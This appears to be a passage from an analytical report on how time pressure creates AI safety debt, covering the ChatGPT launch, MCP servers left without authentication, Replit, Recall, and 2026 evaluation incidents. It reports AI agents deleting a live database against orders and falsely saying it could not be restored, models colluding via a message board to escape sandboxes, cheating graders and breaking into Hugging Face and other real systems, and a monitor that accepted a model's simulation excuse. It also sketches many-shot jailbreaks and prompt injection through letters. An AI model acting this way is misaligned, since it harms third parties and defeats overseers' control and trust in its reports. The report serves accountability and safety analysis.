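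Foote and Yoder's own example is the online registration system for a group of programming conferences. It began in 1995 as an experiment and was still running on essentially the same code years later. One of its scripts would have become unusably slow with much more than a hundred registrations, but this did not matter because the conference site could not hold hundreds of people. Foote and Yoder add that programmers seldom write down such practical limits.

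A trial is often safe because of a limit like this. The insurer's agent was harmless because its only users were 20 employees asking about invented claims. If nobody recorded that as the reason for skipping the review, nobody will notice when it stops being true.

Foote and Yoder consider prototypes the best way to learn about a problem. They suggest writing a prototype in a language the team couldn't use for the real product, so that nobody can ship it. The insurer could similarly give the trial agent an account that cannot open real claim files. Someone would then have to request a new account before the agent could go live, and the request would bring in the reviewers.

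In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), all from Google, warned that quick successes with machine learning often lead to massive maintenance costs. They listed several "smells", or signs of a deeper problem. One, the "prototype smell", is regular reliance on a separate environment for small experiments, which may mean that the main system is too brittle to change. They saw a significant danger that time pressure would push the prototype itself into production, and noted that results from small experiments rarely hold at full scale.

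They also described the insurer's problem with the fraud and finance departments, under the name "undeclared consumers". If a model's output is easy to reach, engineers elsewhere will use it without telling anyone, especially when they have a deadline. Improving the model can then break systems its developers don't know about. These observations come from experienced engineers, who did not count how often any of this happened.

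### Shortcuts that programmers admit to

Programmers often mark a shortcut with a comment in the code, such as "TODO: fix this properly". Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt. The project's history gives a date for every comment, so researchers can measure how long the shortcuts last.

Bhatia, Khomh and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software*, compared 318 open-source machine-learning projects with 318 other projects. The median share of comments in which developers admitted technical debt was twice as high in the machine-learning projects. Such comments also appeared sooner, after a median of 10 days compared with 1,405 in the other projects.

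Bhatia and colleagues report that debt lasted a median of 1.1 years in machine learning and 4.1 years elsewhere. These medians seem to cover only the debt that somebody eventually removed, because they also estimate that 89% of machine-learning debt and 94% of other debt survives for at least two years. In 52% of the machine-learning removals, the programmer deleted the whole file, so much of the removed debt disappeared because somebody threw an experiment away.

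*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) repeated the comparison and added projects built around large language models (LLMs), with 159 projects of each kind.

| | LLM projects | Other machine learning | Other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of comments that admit debt | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Median time before a project's first admission | 492 days | 204 days | 1,005 days |
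| Median time a debt survives | 553 days | 401 days | 776 days |
| Debts removed by the end of the study | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| First debt in a file removed | 4.2% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

Machine-learning projects now had only 1.27 times as much admitted debt as other software, and even that difference is uncertain. The researchers read 377 of the comments their software had flagged in LLM projects and found that 44% did not admit any debt. If that rate held for all the flagged comments, the true share in LLM projects would be about 2.2%. A different error rate in the other projects could widen or erase the gap.

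The last row suggests that the earliest shortcuts in a file are almost permanent. Selvanayagam and colleagues think this is because later code comes to depend on them. But if the first debts are included in the overall total, programmers must have removed about 82% of the later ones in LLM projects, and a difference that large may partly reflect how the study tracked comments. Some of the study's times also look wrong. It reports a median of 1,144 days before a file's first debt in LLM projects, but these projects began after November 2022 and the researchers finished collecting data three years later, which is less than 1,144 days.

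Little of this debt concerns safety. Of the LLM debt that the researchers could assign to a stage of development, only 8% was in evaluation and 4% in alignment, and the examples were often features that had not been added. The studies support the idea that shortcuts remain after the rush that led to them is over. They cannot show how long a skipped red-team exercise goes undone, because a programmer may not leave a comment about it.

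### A research preview with millions of users

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" to collect feedback. The New York Times later reported that executives had told staff to release a chatbot about two weeks before the launch, partly because some worried that a rival would release one first. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board at the time of the launch, said in 2024 that the board learned of it from Twitter.

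A million people signed up for ChatGPT within five days of its release, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. OpenAI began selling subscriptions in February and let other companies build the model into their products from March. Later that month it announced plugins, which allowed ChatGPT to browse the web and use other services. In May, the page for free users still carried the words "Free Research Preview".

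Before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI had sold access to similar models and trained ChatGPT to refuse some harmful requests. But it added some basic protections only after a regulator intervened. At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because the service had no age check. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then added an age check, clearer privacy information and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and reopened the service on 28 April.

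The changes Italy required for reopening took at most about four weeks. Adding four weeks would have roughly tripled the two weeks that staff reportedly had before the launch, so OpenAI may have put off safety work to save time. It's also possible that nobody at OpenAI thought a small research preview needed an age check, in which case quicker procedures would have made no difference. OpenAI's staff have said that the chatbot's popularity surprised them. A decision that was reasonable for the expected audience was out of date within a week, and OpenAI kept the "research preview" label for nearly six months.

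### A protocol that got authorization later

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is a standard way for AI applications to use outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers actions, such as searching a database or sending a message, to AI applications that connect to it.

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) did not require servers to check who was calling. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the protocol's origins as a tool for connecting programs on one computer, where an outsider can't normally reach the server. The danger grew when developers put servers on the internet.

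The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol added an authorization scheme based on OAuth, the standard that lets people log in to one service with an account from another (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The scheme did not require servers to restrict access. The June 2025 specification still described authorization as "OPTIONAL", and web-based servers were expected to follow the scheme only if they used authorization (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

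Several groups have since searched the internet for MCP servers. Anvilogic's *No Auth, No Control* (2025) describes a scan by the security company Knostic, and SiliconANGLE (2025) describes one by Bitsight, which assesses companies' cyber risk. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) and the study by Zhou and colleagues give larger counts.

| Published or counted | Source | What the researchers counted | Number |
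|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Anvilogic, on Knostic's scan | Exposed servers | 1,862 |
| December 2025 | SiliconANGLE, on Bitsight's scan | Exposed servers without authorization | About 1,000 |
| April 2026 | Censys | Services reachable from the internet | 12,520 |
| May 2026 | Zhou and colleagues | Live servers, with or without authentication | 7,973 |
| May 2026 | Zhou and colleagues | Live servers without authentication | 3,233 |

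The safest conclusion from the table is that thousands of servers were open more than a year after the protocol gained an authorization scheme. The counts do not give a reliable growth rate, because the groups searched in different ways. Censys had found more than 21,000 servers by 6 May, eight days after its first count, largely because its scanners had only just started looking.

Many of the open servers may have nothing to protect. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection and found that most were tests or demonstrations. One was a real customer database with more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and addresses. Its owner had intended it for internal use and had left out authentication by mistake.

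Wiz, which sells cloud security, reports in *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* that about 42% of the exposed servers it studied returned real data when somebody called a tool, and about 10% gave access to a sensitive system. One returned a named person's retirement-account balance without requiring a login. Many servers stored the password to the database behind them and used it for anyone who sent a request.

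The two companies disagree about whether servers have moved to newer versions of the protocol. Wiz writes that nearly all still use the original version, while Censys found 89.4% on the version from March 2025. The scanning method may explain the difference. When a program connects, it proposes a version, and a server that supports that version uses it. A scanner that proposes the old version will therefore record servers as using it, even if most of them also support the new one.

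Adding authorization does not guarantee security either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. These were the ones they could test from start to finish, out of 2,428 with OAuth, so the rest may be better or worse.

Meanwhile, the number of systems that depend on the protocol has grown. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of its software kits a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. For the July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a formal policy for retiring old features without breaking what developers have built. The policy is sensible, but it also means that an insecure feature takes longer to remove than it would have in 2024. Attackers have also had time to take an interest. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) analyzed 14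 days of logs from a small web server that ran no MCP software and found that somebody was systematically searching for MCP software on it.

Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* attributes the weakness to security mechanisms arriving after companies had already built the protocol into their systems. There is no public evidence that Anthropic left out authorization to meet a deadline. The debt seems to have come mostly from a change of use, because a design that was reasonable for one computer was poorly suited to the internet. The design might well have passed a faster security review in November 2024.

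### Replit and Recall

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app and had told the agent to make no further changes. The agent deleted the app's live database anyway, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then wrote that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it with Replit's rollback feature.

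The agent could do this because the app used the same database during development and in real use. This is convenient for a prototype because changes take effect immediately. It becomes dangerous once the database holds data that matters, and users may not notice when that happens. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced within days that the company had started to separate development and production databases automatically.

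Software engineers have kept development and production apart for decades, so Replit did not need new research to add this separation. Its quick start suggests that the work took fairly little effort and that the company had put other features first, although it may already have been working on the change. Making the separation a default was important because the users who need it most don't know that their prototype has become a product.

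Microsoft faced a similar choice with Recall and chose the slower option. Recall is a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds so users can search for anything they have seen. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 for laptops going on sale on 18 June. Security researchers who obtained early versions found that Recall kept its text records in an unencrypted database, which malicious software on the computer could copy.

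On 7 June, Microsoft promised to encrypt the data better and to leave Recall off unless the user turned it on. Six days later it withdrew the feature from the laptops' launch. Microsoft then rebuilt Recall to process the pictures in a protected part of the computer and to require users to confirm their identity before searching. Volunteer testers got it in November 2024, and general release began in April 2025, about ten months after the original date.

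Microsoft could wait partly because nobody depended on Recall yet and the laptops worked without it. If millions of people had already built up months of searchable history, the company would have had to convert that data or delete it. Outsiders found the problems and created the pressure to fix them, so the delay does not show that Microsoft's own review worked well. The ten months also did not clear all the debt. In December 2024, Tom's Hardware found that the test version still saved some credit card numbers that its filter should have caught.

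### How old evidence stops counting

A system's safety debt can grow even if nobody changes its code, because safety tests apply only to the conditions in which they were run. One of these conditions is context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers described an attack that fills a long prompt with up to 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions. The more exchanges the prompt contained, the more likely the model was to answer a real harmful question. Tests with short prompts would therefore have stopped being good evidence of a model's safety once its context limit was raised.

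New tools have the same effect, and their risks can also combine. Suppose one version of the insurer's agent reads letters from strangers, another opens private claim files and a third sends email. Each might pass a review on its own. An agent with all three abilities could follow instructions hidden in a letter, open a claim file and email it to the attacker. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta".

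Sculley and colleagues described a related problem in older machine-learning systems as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The work of checking combinations grows faster than the number of tools. If the insurer needs two days to test each tool and half a day to test each pair, three tools take 7.5 days and ten take 42.5. Testing tools in groups of three would add more. A team that reviews only the newest tool will spend two days and leave every combination untested.

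One of Wallich and Douglas's debt cards for the insurer's agent might develop as follows, with invented entries.

| | January: chatbot | April: reads claim files | July: approves payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can do | Answer general questions about policies | Also open a customer's claim and letters | Also pay claims of up to $500 |
| Evidence | 300 test questions | The same 300 questions | The same questions and a test of payment amounts |
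| Gap | No tests of long conversations | No tests of hidden instructions in letters | No tests of whether a letter can trigger a payment |
| Work to close it | 3 days | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Protection in the meantime | Customers can ask for a person | Staff read 25 conversations a week | Staff also check payments once a day |
| Who will do the work | Product team | Product team | Nobody, because the team has moved on |

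By July, the 300 test questions from January cover only a small part of what the agent now does. The April gap also makes the July one worse, because hidden instructions that could once produce a bad answer or reveal a file can now also move money. Two weeks of work in April would have fixed most of this before the payments team built on the agent.

The card would be more useful if it also listed the changes that make its evidence out of date, such as a new model, tool or group of users. Somebody would then have a reason to look at it in April. Without such a list, even an accurate card can sit in a folder and be of no use.

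### Whether there is time to stop the harm

The team can't close every gap before launch, so it needs to know which ones it can safely leave open for a while. Wallich and Douglas offer a test for this. Harm is containable only if it takes longer to occur than the developer needs to detect and stop it:

time for harm to occur > time to detect it + time to stop it

The insurer's agent passes this test as a chatbot and fails it once it can make payments. These times are invented.

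| | Chatbot gives a wrong appeal deadline | Agent pays a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Time until harm occurs | 30 days, when the customer misses the deadline | 1 hour, when the money leaves |
| Time to detect | 7 days | 24 hours |
| Time to stop | 1 day | 1 hour |
| Result | Containable, with 22 days to spare | Not containable, 24 hours too late |

The company could make the false payments containable by holding every payment for 48 hours. A programmer might set that up in a day, whereas the missing tests would take six weeks. The hold would greatly reduce the exposure but leave the principal of the debt unchanged, and customers would get their money two days later. The test is probably most useful for finding protections like this, which take little work and can be in place before the full review.

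The seven days the table gives for detection apply only to common mistakes. Staff who read 25 of 250 conversations a week will quickly notice a mistake that the chatbot makes every day. But if only one conversation a week goes wrong, they have a 10% chance of reading it, and will need ten weeks on average to find an example. By then the first customers will have missed their deadlines.

Some attacks may never be detected. Wiz points out that a malicious request to an open MCP server looks almost the same as a legitimate one, because the server sends the database the same kind of query with the same stored password. The owner sees no failed logins and gets no alert. An attacker who goes undetected has time to take the data even if it leaves slowly.

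Automated systems can also do great damage before people work out what is wrong. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of old experimental code that nobody had removed. At that rate, about $10 million a minute, the firm would have lost about $50 million even if staff had needed only five minutes to understand the problem and stop the system.

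The test leaves out whether anyone can undo the harm. Replit's agent deleted the database too quickly for Lemkin to stop it, but he got the data back. He could not have undone the harm if the agent had published the records instead. A card should also state whether the company can reverse the harm and whether anyone has tried restoring the backup.

### Would developers keep the cards honestly?

Programmers admit to shortcuts when they lose nothing by it. The studies of code comments found thousands of admissions that no manager had asked for. But of the 211 genuine admissions that Selvanayagam and colleagues read, 68 explained too little for the researchers to classify them.

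A debt card is much riskier to write than a comment. If the insurer's card states that a letter might trigger a false payment and this later happens, a customer's lawyer can use the card to show that the company knew about the risk. The team may instead write "further testing planned", which is true but doesn't describe the risk. A manager can also soften what others wrote, as happened at Google before the launch of Bard.

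Cards could even make it easier to launch too early. A manager who would hesitate to ignore a gap may feel comfortable launching with it recorded on a card, because the card makes the risk look managed. To prevent this, the company could give each card an end date, when the risky feature switches off unless somebody has closed the gap or a senior manager signs an extension. The product team would then have to argue for keeping the gap open, instead of the reviewers arguing for closing it. If reviews are slow, though, managers will soon sign extensions out of habit.

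The company can check whether the team keeps the register honestly by comparing it with incidents. After each incident, somebody outside the product team would look up whether a card had described the gap. If cards covered only two of the last ten incidents, the register is missing most of the important debt, however long it is. An honest team can also miss gaps. The owner of the open customer database that Zhou and colleagues found, for example, did not know that it lacked authentication.

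## What incident reports say about time pressure

When an AI system causes harm, its developer often has to explain which safety step failed. Many companies publish a post-mortem, their own account of what went wrong and how they will prevent a repeat. To judge whether lack of time caused the failure, we can ask which step the company missed or cut short, whether anyone gave time as the reason, how long the repair took, and what else could explain it.

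The length of the repair matters because a step that takes an hour is unlikely to have delayed a launch. Repair time is only a rough guide, though, since after an incident a company can assign its best people to a problem that had waited in a queue for months.

A post-mortem may also leave out a deadline that did matter. Engineers often write "blameless" post-mortems, which focus on weaknesses in the system instead of individuals' mistakes, so that staff will speak openly. Anthropic took this approach to its incidents of 2026. It is a good way to find faults, but a report that avoids blaming anyone is unlikely to mention a manager who refused to move a date. The threat of lawsuits gives companies another reason to omit such details.

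### Bing, ChatGPT and Grok

In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India. A joint Microsoft and OpenAI safety board was supposed to review new models before the public used them, but Microsoft started the test without the board's approval. The New York Times reported this in June 2024, based on what Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, had heard at the company. Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that a small test had included results from an early version of GPT-4 before the board reviewed it, and said the board had approved it afterwards.

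Neither company seems to have explained why Microsoft did not wait. The board may have been too slow, or Microsoft may have thought that a small test did not count as a release, in which case a faster board would have made no difference. Microsoft also believed in testing with the public. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, as saying in February 2023, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." The race that ChatGPT set off can't be the reason, because a user in India complained about the chatbot's rudeness a week before ChatGPT came out.

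OpenAI published a detailed account of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong. Before release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, had expert testers try the update by hand, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how different groups respond to two versions. The evaluation scores were good and the users liked the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression.

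OpenAI wrote that it had wrongly trusted good A/B test results over the testers' doubts. It did not blame a deadline. A longer A/B test would probably have produced similar results, because many people like flattery. Investigating the testers' doubts might have helped more, but OpenAI described its choice as whether to withhold the update and did not mention a short delay for further tests.

OpenAI reversed the update quickly. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch. Anthropic researchers had published tests for sycophancy in 2023, so OpenAI could have added one long before the update. Running it would probably have taken little time, but OpenAI would first have had to decide that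 sycophancy was important enough to block a launch.

xAI's chatbot Grok answers users on the social network X. Its behaviour depends partly on a prompt, a set of standing instructions that staff can change in minutes. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt to make Grok give a particular answer on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. According to xAI, the change circumvented its code review process and broke its rules.

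A reviewer would probably have refused the change, and a person who expects a refusal gains nothing from a faster review, though there may have been nobody awake to review it at that hour. After the incident, xAI promised controls to stop employees from changing Grok's prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, an update to the software around Grok accidentally brought back old instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, and another told it to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. For about 16 hours, Grok echoed extremist posts, and some of its replies praised Hitler. xAI removed the old code and rebuilt that part of the system.

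xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, the day after it stopped the July problem, so its staff may well have been in a hurry. But the company blamed the old code and did not say what review the update had gone through. Having Grok answer a few hundred posts, some of them extremist, might have revealed the problem in an afternoon.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

Of these incidents, only the break-in at Hugging Face has direct testimony about a release schedule. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The models were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they left messages for each other on a shared internal service, used it to reach the internet, and looked there for the answers to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's systems because they thought the answers might be there.

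OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists monitoring among the missing safeguards. The company already had a system that read models' reasoning and flagged dangerous plans. It covered many major training runs and most staff use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The July version might have done worse, because staff have since improved their monitoring using lessons from the incident.

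An extra alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the test, and OpenAI had already missed several chances to stop it. The dates below come from OpenAI's blog post and the technical report it published the same day.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed agents using the message board and the internet | The leaders who handled the July problems did not understand how serious this was |
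| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | Staff on call traced it to the test and decided not to stop it |
| 4–5 July | The agents overloaded the shared service | Staff took it offline and blocked the known weaknesses |
| 7 July | | The tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer |
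| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to the agents' activity | OpenAI linked its models to the break-in and began to contain them |

OpenAI does not mention a deadline in its blog post. It attributes the incident to the models' training, tasks that seemed impossible, missing safeguards, unknown flaws in another company's software and a poor response to early warnings.

According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two OpenAI employees emailed executives months before the Hugging Face incident because they thought the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) quotes a passage in which the employees also say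 that the company introduced no additional security protocols.

The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than that of Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, who says that greed caused the incident and that OpenAI should replace its management. If the employees' account is right, executives knew of concerns about monitoring and gave the release schedule as a reason to keep going. But the tests that went wrong do not seem to have been holding up a launch. The model mainly responsible for the break-in was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already come out as a preview in June. Still, if OpenAI had improved its monitoring after the emails, the improvements might also have covered the July tests.

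If the schedule did contribute, the slow step was the safety test itself, and the shortcut was to run it without enough protection. Monitoring can also slow testing. OpenAI's new monitoring needs 20% more computing, so ten days of tests would take twelve on the same computers.

Yang Liang (2026), summarising the newspaper's article for the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes every report about safety seriously but recognises that it has to improve faster. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) says that some staff had raised concerns with leaders and the board since before ChatGPT came out, and came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with rivals than about security. This supports the idea that competition affected OpenAI's priorities, but the complaints were about security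 in general and can't show why the company left these particular tests unmonitored.

The repair took much longer than the two days OpenAI spent on the problem in early July. On 26 August, more than five weeks after OpenAI discovered its role in the break-in, some research was slowly resuming and other work still needed upgrades. In late September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training again, as Fortune later reported. Most of the repair, though, was a rebuild of the research systems, and extending an existing monitor to one more kind of test would surely have been faster.

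OpenAI now also expects staff to pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the alert on 27 June had counted as that severe, this rule would probably have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in.

### An open connection at Anthropic

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, Anthropic started to search its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In three incidents, Claude was supposed to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers but broke into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026. Each time, the prompt had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access.

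All four tests came from the same contractor, Irregular, and Anthropic attributes the open connection in the first three cases to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Nobody had properly checked the connections before the tests began. Live monitoring or a closer look at the records could also have revealed the problem sooner. A basic check for internet access takes minutes, although looking for every hidden route takes much longer.

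Anthropic doesn't mention a deadline as a cause. That spring, it had paused most new product features and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but it acknowledges that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

The models' behaviour was also to blame. Anthropic first wrote that the incidents were closer to operational failures because Claude had believed the real systems were part of a simulation. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had acted recklessly. In a simulation based on these events, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

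Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. None of them had included a cybersecurity task that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Running the same checks for another month would probably not have revealed the misalignment.

Haste did affect the investigation. Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it used a search that missed the records containing the fourth incident. It also relied too much on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. Correcting these mistakes took until September. The early report was probably still worthwhile, because it encouraged other companies to search their own records.

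The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports a similar incident at Meta, in which a model that was supposed to attack a fictional company in a test broke into a real one whose website had the same name. Meta said that Irregular had mistakenly given the model internet access, and Anthropic said its first three cases involved the same misconfiguration. At least four incidents at two companies therefore seem to come from one mistake, so counting them separately would overstate the number of independent failures. According to Yang, Google has also disclosed that a model left its test environment and attacked other systems.

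Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. By 31 August, it had resumed both its own tests and those run by outsiders, under new rules. Evaluators must now check the environment before each evaluation, confirm that the tasks can be solved, state which systems the model may attack, and watch the tests as they run. They should also first ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access.

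These repairs make the safety procedure longer. If the new checks took two days of a ten-day testing window and the developer didn't extend it, fixing one gap would create another, because evaluators would have only eight days left to test the model.

### Safeguards missing inside the company

Both OpenAI and Anthropic ran these tests without some of the safeguards that protect the public versions of their models. Switching off the filters that block hacking makes sense, because they would hide how well the model can hack. A monitor would not hide this, because it can let the model work on its task and stop the run only if the model tries to leave the test environment.

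The protective instructions and software around the public ChatGPT could have reduced the model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents.

The problem may extend beyond tests of hacking. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, as saying that models used inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Chan thought missing safeguards and too little red-teaming may have contributed to some of the recent incidents, but he did not cite a specific case.

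The order of work before a release makes such gaps more likely. Companies wait to test their safeguards until they are nearly final, but staff use and test the model well before then. A team short of time may also protect customers first, because the launch depends on it, and protect internal use later. This is one reason some researchers want testing to begin during training.

More monitoring would not remove all the danger. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning after a run, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor, too, had accepted the model's arguments that everything was a simulation. In Anthropic's tests, its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour.

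### When a longer test adds risk

In the incidents of 2026, the safety tests themselves led to the harm, so it matters where the extra testing takes place. If each run has the same small chance of causing an incident, then

expected incidents = number of runs × chance per run

Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in about 47,000. At that rate, an evaluator would have about a 19% chance of causing at least one incident in 10,000 runs and 65% in 50,000. These estimates assume that the runs were independent and equally risky, but some tasks were much more likely than others to lead to an incident. Whatever the exact rate, doubling the number of tests in an insecure environment doubles the expected number of incidents, and making each run ten times safer allows ten times as many tests for the same risk.

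Longer individual runs can be dangerous too. Each run in Anthropic's incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. OpenAI found that agents using unusually high reasoning effort were mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

Many of those agents were working on tasks they could not solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Most agents had found the answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they got them. Many kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores. The test remained dangerous even though OpenAI was no longer learning what it had set out to measure.

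Some behaviour appears only after many hours of work, so evaluators need long tests in an environment that can contain the model and let it give up safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses the Hugging Face incident to argue that AI companies should slow down so that safety work can catch up. The incidents support this only if the companies use some of the extra time to make their tests secure.

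### Where time pressure fits

In the table, "documented" means that someone testified about pressure to keep to a schedule, not that anyone has proved the pressure caused the incident.

| Time pressure | Incident | Missing or weak step | Repair | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented | Hugging Face, 2026 | Monitoring, and stopping the test after early warnings | More than five weeks, with some work still on hold | Models' training, unsolved tasks, poor communication |
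| Plausible | Bing in India, 2022 | The safety board's approval | Not known | Microsoft may not have considered a small test a release |
| Plausible | Grok, July 2025 | Probably a test of the updated instructions | About 16 hours to stop the behaviour | Forgotten code |
| Evidence points elsewhere | GPT-4o, April 2025 | A test for sycophancy | About four days to restore the old version | Too much trust in scores and users' reactions |
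| Evidence points elsewhere | Grok, May 2025 | Code review | xAI promised new controls within days | Someone deliberately avoided the review |
| Evidence points elsewhere | Anthropic's four incidents, 2026 | A check of the internet connection, and live monitoring | Less than six weeks to resume tests | A misunderstanding with a contractor, models' training |

The repair times do not measure how long each missing step would have taken before the incident. The GPT-4o figure, for instance, is the time it took to remove the bad update, not the time it would have taken to build a good test for sycophancy.

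### Shortcuts that never become incidents

These cases can't show how often time pressure leads developers to skip safety work, because a skipped step that does no visible harm rarely leads to a report. Suppose developers release 200 systems, half of them in a hurry, and skip a safety step in 60 of the hurried releases and 20 of the others. If one in 20 of those 80 skipped steps leads to a public incident, there are four such incidents, three of them after hurried releases. Another 16 incidents have other causes.

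In this invented example, hurried releases are three times as likely as other releases to skip a step. Somebody who reads all 20 incident reports may wrongly conclude that time pressure hardly matters, because the reports include only three hurried shortcuts and the other 76 skipped steps do not appear in any report.

Published cases can also exaggerate the role of deadlines. A warning that managers ignored makes a better news story than a launch they quietly postponed. People who left a company after a disagreement may also be more willing to talk to reporters than those who were content with its decisions.

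Even serious incidents can stay hidden if nobody looks for them. Anthropic discovered the January incident only in August. When it published its first report, it had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million records and found no further case as severe. A company that does not search its records will have fewer incidents to report, so a low number of reported incidents is not good evidence that its tests are safe.

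Outside investigators have so far concentrated on how the models behaved. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked at OpenAI over a total of six days. METR's investigation at Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and includes access to employees, who may share confidential information.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that focusing on the models could help OpenAI defend itself by drawing attention away from management's decisions. They list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. Investigators who can demand emails and schedules could find out whether anyone at OpenAI proposed monitoring the July tests, how long it would have taken, and why it did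 not happen.

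## Whether more review time makes releases safer

Cutting a safety review from two weeks to two days creates safety debt only if the other twelve days would have made the release safer. Developers rarely find out, because they can't release the same model after each length of review and compare the results. Much of the evidence therefore comes from medicines and ordinary software, and it is mixed.

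### A danger found after two months

The most direct evidence in AI comes from an April 2025 Financial Times report. OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4, and they discovered some concerning capabilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly (2025). Testers who had only days with later models would have had little chance of finding similar capabilities.

Suppose testers take 60 days on average to find a danger and have the same chance of finding it each day. A one-week test then has an 11% chance of finding it, a one-month test 39% and a six-month test 95%. With ten times as many testers, the one-week chance would rise to 69%, but only if they can divide up the search. If a tester has to see how the model reacts to one idea before thinking of the next, extra testers help much less.

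It is not publicly clear what the capabilities were, or how many hours of work went into those two months. GPT-4's testers also had to invent many of their methods. Their experience suggests that an unfamiliar danger can take months to notice, but it is a poor guide to how long the next model needs, because a team that already knows what to look for can test for the same danger on the first day.

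### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The closest thing to a measurement comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees towards the reviews, and the FDA has to finish nine out of ten by a deadline or risk losing some of that money. The deadline is six months for drugs that promise a significant improvement. For other drugs, it was twelve months until 1997, when it became ten.

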